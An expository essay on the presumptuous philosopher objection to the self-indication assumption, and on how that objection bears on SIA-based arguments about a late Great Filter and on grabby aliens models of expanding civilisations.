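# The presumptuous philosopher objection to SIA arguments about the Great Filter and grabby aliens

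## The presumptuous philosopher case and how defenders of SIA answer it

The presumptuous philosopher, a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, is the best-known objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA is a rule in anthropic reasoning, which deals with what observers can infer from their own existence and their place in the world. Under SIA, your existence favours a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that the hypothesis implies. Whether the objection succeeds matters outside the philosophy of probability, because several arguments about extraterrestrial life and human extinction have SIA as a premise.

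Those arguments concern the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a given lifeless planet produces a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Let p be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilisation then expands through space. The sky looks empty, so pq is presumably very small, but this does not show which of the two is small. The hard part is behind us if p is tiny, but a tiny q would mean a late filter, the part of the Great Filter that a civilisation at our stage still has to pass. SIA favours a higher p because it implies more civilisations like ours, and on that basis Katja Grace argued in 2010 that most of the filter lies ahead. Later authors built SIA into models of expanding alien civilisations.

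### One coin toss under two rules

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Ken Olum (2000) imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, each alone in a numbered room. You wake in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your number. SIA weights each outcome by the number of people in your position, so the odds are 100 to 1 for tails, a probability of 0.99. You then learn that your room number is 7. Exactly one person would see that number whichever way the coin landed, so the odds return to even.

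The rival rule is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which is the set of observers you treat as the pool. Somebody wakes up whichever way the coin falls, so waking is no evidence and the probability of tails stays at one half. Seeing the number 7 on your door is evidence, because the chance of drawing room 7 is one in ten on heads and one in a thousand on tails. This makes the odds 100 to 1 for heads.

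With birth order in place of room numbers, this becomes the doomsday argument, in which your early position among all the humans who will ever live is evidence that there will not be many more. SIA cancels that argument exactly, because it raises the probability of a large population by the same factor that your early position lowers it.

SSA also requires deciding who belongs in the reference class. In a variant of Olum's, tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. Under SSA, a human in room 7 should be 99% confident of heads if chimpanzees belong to the class, and 50% confident if they do not. SIA gives 50% either way.

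### Bostrom's case

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines physicists in the year 2100 who have two candidate theories left, T1 and T2, which theoretical considerations support equally. The universe is finite on both, but it holds 10^24 observers on T1 and 10^36 on T2. A simple experiment will falsify one of them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely. Under SIA the philosopher is right, because multiplying the even starting odds by the ratio of observers, 10^36/10^24, gives odds of 10^12 to 1 in favor of T2.

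Suppose the physicists run an experiment anyway, and its result is a billion times more probable if T1 is true. That would settle any ordinary dispute. Under SIA, T2 is still favoured by a thousand to one (10^12 / 10^9), and T1 becomes the more probable theory only if the result favours it by more than a trillion to one.

According to the objection, if SIA is correct, then the presumptuous philosopher is right, but the philosopher plainly isn't, so SIA is incorrect. Anyone who accepts this can't rely on any argument that has SIA as a premise, including those about the Great Filter. The conclusions of those arguments might still be true, but they would need other support.

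Bostrom finds the verdict unacceptable because nothing in cosmology offsets SIA's bias towards populous worlds. In the doomsday argument, an equal and opposite shift cancels the one from SIA, but that shift requires you to know your place in the sequence, and nobody knows their place among all the observers in the cosmos. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, tried to remove this contrast by running the doomsday argument for someone who doesn't know their position. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defended Bostrom and argued that the attempt fails.

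The more basic objection concerns sampling. Suppose a messenger picks someone at random from all possible people, checks whether that person exists, and reports back. A report that the person exists would be evidence for a more populous world. Bostrom denies that you are in the position of someone receiving such a report, because only people who exist can ask the question, so you could never have learned that you don't exist.

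The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001), adds that SIA lends support to lunatic theories as long as they involve enough observers. In an example taken from Olum, a crank claims that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". However confident scientists are that this is rubbish, they are unlikely to put its probability below one in 10^(10^100), so SIA favours the crank's theory. Ćirković also complains that SIA would favour 10^99 observers in a planetary system over a billion. This complaint is weaker, because SIA applies only when other things are equal, and thermodynamics already rules out the larger figure.

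### Do large worlds deserve a lower starting probability?

Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories really were about equally likely beforehand. He compares the case to one in which physicists agree on a single theory with many universes, some a trillion times larger than others. Everyone would bet that they lived in a large one. Olum holds that observers who might have existed should be treated the same as observers who do, so the bet should not change when only one of the universes is real.

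Olum supports this with a variant of the coin toss in which tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some number N that you know. If N is zero, your existence proves tails. Under SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly to zero as N shrinks, whereas under SSA it stays at one half as long as N is at least one, then drops to zero when N is zero. This jump is odd, though a follower of Bostrom can reply that your existence should become evidence precisely when heads would have created nobody.

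Olum accepts the verdict but tries to soften it. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today and you refuse, you must think the chance of payment is below one in ten. You also refuse if the stranger promises ten million, so your estimate has fallen at least in proportion to the promise. Perhaps theories of very large universes deserve the same suspicion. If a theory's starting probability falls in proportion to the size of its universe, T2 starts out a trillion times less likely than T1. SIA then makes the two theories equally likely, and the physicists still need to do their experiment.

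Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), regard the original verdict as "something close to a reductio" and give the softened version little credit. They argue that Occam's razor counts against surplus theory, and that nobody takes it to count against surplus matter. Working cosmologists show no preference for small universes. The thought experiment also stipulates that the two theories start out equally probable, so it is not affected by the claim that real theories would not.

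They also construct a second case, in which T3 and T4 describe universes of the same size, so the size penalty makes no difference. Observers are a trillion times denser on T4, so SIA again favours it by a trillion to one. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars to the physicists' one thousand that an experiment will favour T4, and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, so the philosopher still favours T4 by a million to one and makes the same bet again. Olum could penalise the number of observers instead, but that would cancel SIA completely and bring back the doomsday argument.

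This defeats the size penalty, but the defence that simply accepts SIA's verdict is harder to refute. The philosopher looks foolish partly because the story stipulates that T3 is true. If the story were repeated many times, with T3 and T4 true equally often, nearly all the observers who took the philosopher's bet on T4 would win. Evidence can also change the philosopher's mind. A second independent test against T4 would bring the odds to even, and a third would put T3 ahead by a million to one.

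### The price of rejecting SIA

Later defenders have mostly stopped trying to explain the verdict away. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, considers it a real problem for SIA but argues that SSA has worse problems. SSA leads to comparable presumptuousness about science, shifts credence strongly towards solipsism, and depends on reference classes that nobody knows how to draw. Carlsmith calls the case a "good bullet", a bad result worth accepting to keep the theory. He compares it with the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Some philosophers have tried hard to avoid that conclusion and ended up with claims that look worse.

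A critic can answer that SSA's problems support SIA only if no better theory is available, and Carlsmith leaves room for an undiscovered "Anthropic Theory X" that would beat both. The comparison with population ethics also helps the critic a little, because philosophers still dispute the repugnant conclusion.

Adelstein (2024) argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that every view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with stranger results of the same kind. One example is a device that will destroy the world only if a random number generator, which produces a number from 1 to 50, comes up 47. On population figures used elsewhere in the paper, there will be 100 billion people if humanity ends soon and 100 quadrillion if it does not, and you are among the first 100 billion. With all humans in the reference class, SSA gives your early position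 a probability of 1 if the device goes off and one in a million if it does not. That multiplies the odds on 47 by a million, from 1 to 49 to about 20,000 to 1, so SSA implies that you should be 99.995% sure of the number before the generator has run. Under SIA, your existence also favors the larger future by a factor of a million, which returns the odds to 1 to 49.

Bostrom had described a similar case. Adam resolves to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. He then expects the deer to appear. According to Adelstein, Bostrom argued in 2001 that this expectation was reasonable for someone in such an unusual position. Ćirković defends such cases by distinguishing objective chance from an observer's credence. On this view, the generator still has a one in fifty chance of producing 47, and only the observer's estimate has changed.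 This does not answer the objection, which is about the estimate. Someone who knows that the chance is one in fifty, and has no information from the future, seems unjustified in being sure of 47.

The critic does better by changing the reference class. Bostrom and Ćirković favour a theory in which the class can vary with what you know at a given moment. People who know they live before the draw need not count themselves among those who live after it, so their credence in 47 stays at one in fifty. Adelstein's claim is too strong as it stands, because this theory avoids the result.

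Adelstein illustrates a problem for the critic by imagining an Adam who does not yet know that he is the first human. Adam gives equal credence to two hypotheses: that the first human has no descendants, and that there will be ten billion humans in total. Then a voice tells him that he is the first. He was certain to be first if the first human has no descendants, but had only a one-in-ten-billion chance of being first if there are ten billion humans. By ordinary Bayesian updating, he should now be nearly sure that he will have no descendants. If he stays at 50%, he has failed to update on relevant evidence. The critic must say that Adam's reference class changed when he heard the voice, so his earlier credences no longer constrain his later ones.

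The same choice arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of each waking. "Thirders", whose answer corresponds to SIA, give heads a probability of one third when she wakes; "halfers" give it one half. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* points out that when tails brings a great many wakings, a thirder wakes almost certain of tails, which is virtually the position of Bostrom's philosopher. But a halfer who updates in the usual way becomes just as certain of heads on learning that this is the first waking.

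"Double halfers" reject both, and stay at one half before and after. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, discusses a version in which the experimenters also toss a coin on Tuesday, with no effect on Beauty. Asked on waking whether today's toss lands heads, a double halfer who divides the tails case equally between the two days must answer 5/8, which is one half from the case where Monday's coin lands heads plus one eighth from the case where it is Tuesday and the second coin lands heads. A thirder answers one half. Ackermans argues that double halfers must let the known chance fix their credence in Monday's toss but not in today's, and that thirders do not have this problem. The paper is about Beauty, so it supports SIA in cosmology only to the extent that possible people are like possible wakings.

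### Is existing a piece of evidence?

Adelstein also argues that the presumptuous philosopher case is less strange than the bomb, because SIA never justifies confidence about a chance event still to come, though it does justify confidence about past ones. Suppose a poker game a century ago would have made the population vastly larger only if it produced a run of royal flushes. SIA implies that you should believe the royal flushes happened. Adelstein compares this with believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, since we accept unlikely past events when they explain what we now observe. The contrast between past and future is a fair point for SIA. The comparison with Caesar is less convincing, because both sides accept historical records as evidence but disagree about whether one's own existence is evidence.

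A further example, the Presumptuous Hatcher, addresses that disagreement. There are a googolplex of eggs. Either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do, and you find that you have hatched. This surely supports the first hypothesis, since your egg was far more likely to hatch if they all did. Adelstein then supposes that everyone had a few seconds to think in the egg before learning whether it would hatch. Those people could plainly treat hatching as evidence, and it would be odd if a few seconds of prior thought made all the difference. Adelstein concludes that the presumptuous philosopher is in the same position as the hatcher, except that there is no egg.

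Bostrom's remark about the messenger suggests where a critic should object. A person thinking inside an egg already exists and could fail to hatch, so they learn something by hatching. If the eggs are silent, with nobody thinking inside them, there is nobody for whom failing to hatch would have been an outcome. Even a critic who accepts the argument for silent eggs can reject its extension to cosmology. The eggs are real objects, equally numerous on both hypotheses, so there is an actual pool to draw from. T1 and T2 provide no such pool, and assuming a pool of possible people assumes what SIA's defenders need to show. Adelstein makes the opposite complaint, that the presumptuous philosopher objection works only on someone who already thinks about existence in SSA's way. Both complaints seem right, so the intuition about the philosopher carries some weight against SIA but falls well short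 of refuting it.

Adelstein also turns the charge of presumption against SSA. In a hypothetical case, archaeologists find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us. A philosopher who follows SSA declares the data wrong, because with so many earlier people it would be too unlikely to find oneself living so late. A critic of SIA can only concede that this is bad and add that SIA and SSA may both be presumptuous.

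Finally, Adelstein observes that nobody should be certain of SIA, so nobody should be as confident as the philosopher. Someone who splits their confidence equally between SIA and a rule that makes T1 and T2 equally likely, then averages the two, will put T2 at about 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1 instead of a trillion to 1. This works as a defence of reasonable people but not of SIA, because the objection was about what follows if SIA is true. A person who avoids the trillion-to-one odds by doubting SIA must also apply the same doubt to any conclusion about the Great Filter that depends on SIA.

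### Infinite worlds

Defenders of SIA concede that it has a difficulty with infinite universes. If the hypothesis that the universe is infinite and has infinitely many observers starts with any probability above zero, SIA raises its probability to one. Bostrom called this a "heavy conclusion" in an August 1998 email exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, and *Anthropic Bias* raises it as the last consideration before rejecting SIA. Whether the universe is finite is an open scientific question, and SIA would settle it by philosophical argument alone. This is worse than the original case, because enough evidence can overturn odds of a trillion to one but not a probability of one.

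If we are certain that there are infinitely many observers, SIA can no longer compare hypotheses by counting them. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates infinitely many copies of you if it lands heads, and does so twice if it lands tails. SIA would favour tails by two to one if the numbers were finite, but the two infinite totals are the same size. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* questions whether there is any principled way to compare them, or whether we should be comparing totals at all. Carlsmith accepts that infinities are a problem for SIA but replies that they trouble SSA as well, "though perhaps not quite so bad". Adelstein is more willing to accept the result, and holds that SIA gives strong reason to think that every possible person exists.

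An obvious repair is to compare the density of observers, meaning the number in a given volume of space. Ćirković restated Bostrom's case in those terms, partly to make infinite universes tractable. Comparing densities would restore definite odds, but it requires the universe to be fairly uniform on the largest scales, which is not true in some inflationary models. It would also change which theories SIA favours. Bostrom and Ćirković specify that observers are equally dense on T1 and T2, so the repaired rule gives the original philosopher no reason to prefer either. It still favours T4 over T3 by a trillion to one. The Great Filter arguments resemble the choice between T3 and T4, since p is a chance per planet and a higher p means more civilisations like ours in the same volume of space.

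## Katja Grace's argument that the Great Filter lies ahead

Grace (2010) presents the argument in *SIA doomsday* with a toy model of three planets. Each planet can pass through three stages: simple life, a technological civilisation that has not left home, and a civilisation that colonises the galaxy. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage, which represents the small chance of expansion that is compatible with our seeing no aliens. The other two drop out at some earlier, unspecified point. Grace treats three positions for the filter as equally likely.

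| Where the filter falls | Planets with simple life | Planets at our stage | Planets that expand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between life and civilisation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose every entry in the table represents the same number of observers per planet. Under SIA, you update on your existence by multiplying the weight of each possibility by its total population, so the even starting odds become 3:5:7. You then notice that you live at the middle stage, which contains 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of the observers in the three cases. Multiplying by these shares gives odds of 1:1:3, so the probability of a late filter rises from one third to three fifths.

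The shift is modest only because there are three planets. With N planets the final odds are 1:1:N, so with a billion planets the chance that the filter is behind us would be about two in a billion.

Robin Hanson, who proposed the Great Filter in the 1990s, accepted the argument at once. He had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the ordinary doomsday argument, but now found that it supported a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *Very Bad News*, he says he drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and became far more eager to improve refuges.

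### The shift in p and q

The same reasoning works with p and q. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (Mark Xu, 2021) gives an example in which the empty sky fixes pq at about 10^-10. If you spread your credence evenly over the ten orders of magnitude between p = 10^-10 and p = 1, the range from 0.1 to 1 gets 10%.

SIA multiplies your credence in each value of p by p, so each order of magnitude gets ten times the weight of the one below. The top order of magnitude now has 90% of the weight and the next has 9%. Because q must fall as p rises, there is a 90% chance that fewer than one civilisation in a billion expands. The chance that q is above 1% falls from 20% to about one in a hundred million.

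Grace's fuller treatment, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), gives a more extreme case. Someone assigns only a one-in-a-billion chance to half the filter lying ahead, and is otherwise sure that future obstacles stop at most nine civilisations in ten. Under SIA, this person should still end up fairly confident of the large future filter, provided the total filter is big enough. If it spans 24 orders of magnitude, for example, moving half of it into the future makes p at least 10^11 times higher, which turns odds of a billion to one against into a hundred to one in favour.

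Extinction is only one possible explanation for a tiny q. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that interstellar travel might be practically impossible, or that advanced civilisations might stop newcomers from doing anything visible. Civilisations like ours would be common in either case, so SIA favours these explanations as much as it favours self-destruction.

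There is also a limit to how far SIA pushes p up. If civilisations were common enough, we should see some of them, or one of them would have taken Earth before humans evolved. The statistician Radford Neal models this trade-off in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) by weighting each hypothesis by p·exp(−fpV), where f measures how readily a civilisation has noticeable effects elsewhere, and V how many places and times one could have reached us from. The expected number of civilisations that would have interfered with us is fpV, so exp(−fpV) is roughly the chance that none did. The weight peaks at fpV = 1. It is about four times lower when p is a tenth of its value at that peak, and about 800 times lower when p is ten times that value. SIA therefore favours a universe about as crowded as it could be without making it surprising that we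 see no other civilisations.

A smaller f moves the peak towards higher p, so hypotheses on which civilisations fail or stay at home still become more probable. Neal considers one component of f, such as the chance that a civilisation avoids destroying itself. The average estimate of this component starts at 0.111 and falls to between 0.089 and 0.097, depending on V. This is a much smaller shift than in Xu's example, mainly because Neal starts out nearly certain that the component lies between 0.04 and 0.25. That prior gives almost no probability to a filter that stops all but one civilisation in a billion.

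### How closely does this repeat the presumptuous philosopher?

Without SIA, the empty sky is weak evidence of a late filter, so the argument's confidence comes from counting observers. Xu cites work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who found that scientific uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. A sensible person therefore already gives substantial credence to an enormous early filter and expects silence. Xu also notes that what we know about extinction risks and space travel doesn't suggest that almost every civilisation fails.

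Shulman and Bostrom show how little ordinary evidence can weigh against SIA. Suppose intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, and the evidence favours the second possibility by a trillion trillion to one. A follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so rare. They also find that a starting credence of 0.1% in a late filter is enough for SIA to favour it over the view that civilisations are extremely rare. If a late filter made civilisations like ours a million times more common, SIA would turn odds of 999 to 1 against it into about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Bostrom's philosopher tells physicists not to bother with their experiment, and a follower of Grace could dismiss reassuring research on nuclear war or spaceflight for the same reason.

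Grace's argument has one advantage over the original case, because planets provide a pool of candidates that T1 and T2 lack. The galaxy has the same number of planets wherever the filter falls, and any of them might have stayed lifeless, like the silent eggs.

Brian Tomasik's change of mind shows why the pool matters. In *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* Tomasik first objects that the number of alien civilisations seems irrelevant, because we know enough about Earth that exactly one planet in the region could hold our experiences. Tomasik then withdraws the objection because it compares only hypotheses on which you already exist. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth, and that one has life if the filter is early but all four do if it is late. The chance that Earth has life is one quarter if the filter is early and 100% if it is late, so finding life here favours a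 late filter by four to one.

Neal supports this kind of update by imagining a species made of plasma that lives in the atmosphere of every star, however common planetary life is. Those in our sun discover humans and, by ordinary reasoning, take this as evidence that planetary life is common. Their odds shift by the same factor as SIA would shift ours. A follower of SSA can reply that the star-beings could have found Earth dead, whereas we could only have found ourselves on a living planet. Neal answers that SSA can agree with the star-beings only if they and we share a reference class, and that our conclusions about planets would then depend on how many star-beings there are, which seems odd.

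Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, accepts the comparison with Bostrom's philosopher and tries to defend the philosopher's reasoning by assuming a multiverse. Panspermia is the spread of life between planets, in this case planets around different stars. If it works, a single origin of life could seed ten billion planets in a galaxy. Even if universes with panspermia were a million times rarer than universes where life stays on one planet, they would hold about ten thousand times as many inhabited planets. You therefore probably live in one, in which case the beginning of life is not the main filter. Turchin infers that either the filter is ahead or alien civilisations are hiding nearby.

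Turchin needs only SSA because all these universes actually exist. But he acknowledges that the conclusion reverses if panspermia universes are a trillion times rarer. The method also requires conditions to vary between real universes. If p has the same unknown value everywhere, there is no mixture of actual cases to sample from, and the argument needs SIA again.

### Does the starting probability tame the argument?

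Stuart Armstrong, who had at first accepted Grace's argument, soon objected that it depends on the prior. In one example, two possible worlds have an early filter and two have a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. If all four worlds are equally likely, SIA doubles the weight of one early-filter world and one late-filter world, so the chance of a late filter stays at one half. With a different prior, SIA raises the chance of an early filter from 10% to about 12%.

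Grace replied that SIA still favours a late filter among worlds of any given size. Armstrong's cancellation assumes that early-filter worlds are larger, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. Armstrong's objection about timing is harder to dismiss. Suppose life needed billions of years to get going everywhere in the galaxy, met no filter after that, and has only now produced many civilisations at our stage. SIA also favours this world, although nothing in it prevents expansion. The coincidence in timing looks improbable, but a follower of SIA can't reject a populous hypothesis just because its prior probability is low.

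Armstrong later derived a formula that makes SIA look much tamer. Let ρ be the chance that life of the relevant kind arises on a given planet, and let your prior for ρ have mean μ and variance σ². Your existence multiplies the probability of each value of ρ by ρ, so the new mean is the average of ρ² divided by the average of ρ:

μ′ = (μ² + σ²)/μ = μ(1 + σ²/μ²)

The expected density of life therefore rises by a factor of 1 + σ²/μ². For a prior spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean rises from one half to two thirds, and observing one dead planet brings it back to one half. Armstrong also applied the formula to the estimates in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Uncertainty about whether life begins contributes a factor of about 2, and uncertainty about whether it becomes intelligent contributes about 3.5. Because the two are independent, their factors multiply, so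 SIA raises the expected number of civilisations per planet about sevenfold. Armstrong then accounted crudely for the empty sky by excluding any case with more than one civilisation per galaxy, and got an average of 0.56 civilisations per galaxy.

A multiplier of seven is far below a trillion, but Armstrong warned against reading too much into a small multiplier. Suppose life exists on one planet in a trillion under theory T1 and on every planet under T2, and you start with even odds. SIA moves the odds to a trillion to one in favor of T2, yet the expected share of planets with life only doubles, from about one half to about one, because T2 already supplied nearly all the expected life.

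Grace's argument concerns hypotheses that barely affect the mean of p. In Xu's example, SIA raises that mean only from about 0.04 to 0.5, a factor of 11.5. The hopeful hypotheses, on which p is tiny and q is large, contributed almost nothing to the mean, so SIA can all but eliminate them without changing it much. A small multiplier therefore eases the worry about absurd numbers of aliens, but it is little evidence about whether the filter is behind us.

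Neal offers a more useful limit on presumption. Suppose you are unsure how easily single-celled life becomes multicellular, and your average estimate of the chance is 0.111. If no other civilisation could ever reach us, conditioning on your existence would raise the estimate to 0.137. If interference is likely enough (V = 10 in Neal's units), the estimate stays at 0.111, because any increase in p that is compatible with the empty sky is spread across many other factors. You then learn very little from your existence about multicellular life in particular, but you still learn something about p as a whole, which determines how much of the filter is left.

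### What remains without SIA

Grace compares SSA, SIA and full non-indexical conditioning, and finds that the last two reliably raise the expected risk of extinction. Under full non-indexical conditioning, which Neal devised, you take into account that *someone* in the universe has all your knowledge and memories, but not that this person is you. More civilisations at our stage make it more likely that someone with exactly your memories exists, so the rule favours high p much as SIA does.

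Neal's rule is little help to someone who gave up SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher, since it also produces trillion-to-one odds in favour of a larger universe. Neal concedes this, but doubts that our intuitions about such cases are reliable. The rule also stops working in an infinite universe, where somebody is certain to have your memories whatever the value of p.

In Grace's three-planet model, the chance of a late filter under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class contains only observers at our stage, everyone in it is in our position, so the chance stays at 33%. Adding the colonisers raises it to 43%, and adding simple life as well, if it counts as observers, raises it to 45%. These figures assume equal populations at each stage. If the colonisers vastly outnumber everyone else, the chance is 60%, the same as under SIA, because people at our stage are then a tiny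 share of the class wherever the filter lies, but that share is three times larger if the filter is late.

Grace concludes that we should think extinction more likely than we did before, provided we are confident that one of the main anthropic rules is right. The narrow reference class is an exception. With wider classes, the pessimistic result follows from the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, so anyone who rejects that argument has reason to reject this version of Grace's argument too. Bostrom's preferred approach lets the reference class vary with what you know, so people at our stage can leave the colonisers out of it.

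### Simulated observers

Xu, writing from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts SIA for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to Grace's conclusion. Grace's argument depends on the assumption that observers in our situation live only on planets that have not yet expanded into space. An expanding civilisation might simulate its own past, or the histories of other planets, and the simulated people would see what we see. If such a civilisation produced a trillion times as many of these observers per galaxy as short-lived natural civilisations would, SIA would favour expansion by a trillion to one. Even someone who gave simulation a one-in-a-million chance of being possible would still favour expansion by a million to one.

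Shulman and Bostrom had made the same point in 2012. They add that SIA raises one's credence that the simulators have enormous computing resources, so the numbers can grow well beyond a trillion. Simulated observers are most numerous in a world where civilisations claim most of the available resources. Once expansion is frequent enough for that, more frequent expansion adds few observers, while a filter that stops nearly every civilisation leaves the resources unused. SIA then implies that we probably live in a simulation, but it has no strong implication about late filters in the unsimulated world.

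Xu replies that a person who lets observer counts overwhelm the evidence about extinction has no obvious reason to stop when the observers are simulated. Neither Xu nor Shulman endorses SIA here. Both would rather use something like anthropic decision theory, Armstrong's proposal to choose actions in a way that allows for linked copies of oneself, without assigning anthropic probabilities.

A reader replying to Xu distinguishes our own world from the world that might be simulating it. If we are not simulated, simulated people are irrelevant to the comparison, and SIA favours a late filter, as Grace argued. If we are simulated, our history probably stops before expansion, as most simulated histories would, because simulating a civilisation spread across the galaxy in detail would take far more resources than simulating a single planet. On this view, we should expect not to reach the stars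 in either case, and simulation is another way for a late filter to operate.

The part of this response that assumes we are not simulated is sound, and it may be the part that matters for decisions. If our choices affect far more when we are not simulated, we may have reason to act as though we are not, even if we think we probably are. The other part depends on a guess about which simulations simulators would choose to run. It also uses the term "late filter" too loosely, since a simulation being switched off is not evidence of how often real civilisations destroy themselves.

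## SIA applied to models of expanding aliens

Grace's argument leaves out how much space a civilisation occupies once it expands, but later models include it. An expanding civilisation takes over planets where observers like us might otherwise have evolved, so in these models SIA favours universes in which civilisations like ours arise often and rarely displace one another.

### The grabby aliens model

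The best-known of these models was built to explain why humans appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the smallest stars last for trillions of years and may have habitable planets. Our early appearance is even harder to explain if evolution has to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to T^n, so with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

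Models of grabby aliens explain our early arrival in the universe. A grabby civilisation expands quickly, visibly changes the space it holds, and prevents new civilisations from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours can only arise early, so our early arrival is unremarkable.

The model's three parameters are the rate at which grabby civilisations are born, the speed at which they expand, and the power n. Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate by treating our date as typical of the dates on which grabby civilisations begin. They infer that expansion is fast because we see no grabby civilisations in the sky. Slow expanders would look large in our sky long before they arrived, whereas fast ones would arrive soon after their light. They take n to be about 6, based on the timing of events in Earth's history. On these estimates, grabby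 civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The model also implies that q must be below about one in ten thousand for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy.

The original grabby aliens model does not use SIA, which other authors added. Tristan Cook, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), interprets the original as implicitly using SSA, with a reference class of civilisations that have not yet expanded.

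### Does our early arrival support the model?

Cook applied SSA explicitly and reached the opposite conclusion, that we are probably alone in the observable universe. SSA favours hypotheses that make our situation typical. One such hypothesis is that there is a deadline, but another is that planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable.

Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues change reference class partway through their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as Earth, but they conclude that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets. If we use the wider class throughout and long-lived planets are habitable, our appearance on a short-lived planet is evidence that there were few hard steps.

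In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this repeats the original point, which is that explaining our early date requires few hard steps, short-lived planets or a deadline. He added that Cook's priors already favoured few hard steps and short habitable lifetimes. Cook's prior median for the longest habitable lifetime was about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years.

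Hanson is right that the priors matter. When Cook used broad, even priors and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the probability that we are alone fell to 59%. It fell to 40% when Cook's only evidence was that no grabby civilisation had reached us. Cook later agreed that the original priors left out some evidence for more hard steps, but still found the deadline too weak to make up for our being on such a short-lived planet.

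Much therefore depends on whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. The astronomer David Kipping thinks they can't. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers that ocean worlds are common and avoid most of the problems that small stars cause.

Another criticism is that the inference from earliness repeats a fallacy that the philosopher Dennis Dieks identified in the doomsday argument. To treat our date as a surprise, we have to imagine knowing how long stars last and when planets form without knowing when we live. Nobody has been in that position, so it is unclear how probable the grabby hypothesis should seem to someone who is. We could also imagine not knowing whether we belong to a grabby civilisation. If such civilisations fill the universe, nearly all observers belong to one, so the fact that we do not is evidence against the hypothesis.

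Our earliness supports or undermines the grabby hypothesis depending on what we pretend not to know, which seriously weakens the inference from earliness. SIA avoids this problem because it counts only observers in exactly our situation.

### What SIA does to survival and speed

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) applies SIA to a similar model that does not require hard steps. Civilisations at our stage appear at a rate γ in a given volume of empty space. A fraction q of them expand in all directions at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. Expanding civilisations therefore appear at the rate γq, and each fills a volume proportional to v³. If they start at random places, the fraction of space still empty today is exp(−γqv³s), where the constant s reflects how much time and space earlier civilisations have had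 to reach us.

Observers like us can arise only in empty space, so their number is proportional to

γ × exp(−γqv³s)

This has the same form as Neal's weighting for p. Nobody knows γ even roughly, so Olson and Ord give equal credence to each order of magnitude, which makes the prior density proportional to 1/γ. That cancels the γ at the front. Integrating what is left over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s), and s is the same for every hypothesis, so the update is

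P(q) → P(q)/q  and  P(v) → P(v)/v³

with each result rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. SIA favours a higher γ until expanding civilisations have filled much of the universe, which happens when γ is around 1/(qv³s). Halving q doubles that limit, and halving v raises it eightfold.

If you give equal credence to q = 0.5 and q = 0.01, dividing by q gives weights of 2 and 100. The probability of the lower value then rises from 50% to about 98%.

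The update disappears if you were already certain that q or v is extremely close to zero. Expanding civilisations would then leave nearly all of space empty even at the highest plausible γ, so lowering q or v further would not allow for more observers. The formulas apply only when γ could be high enough for expanding civilisations to fill the universe.

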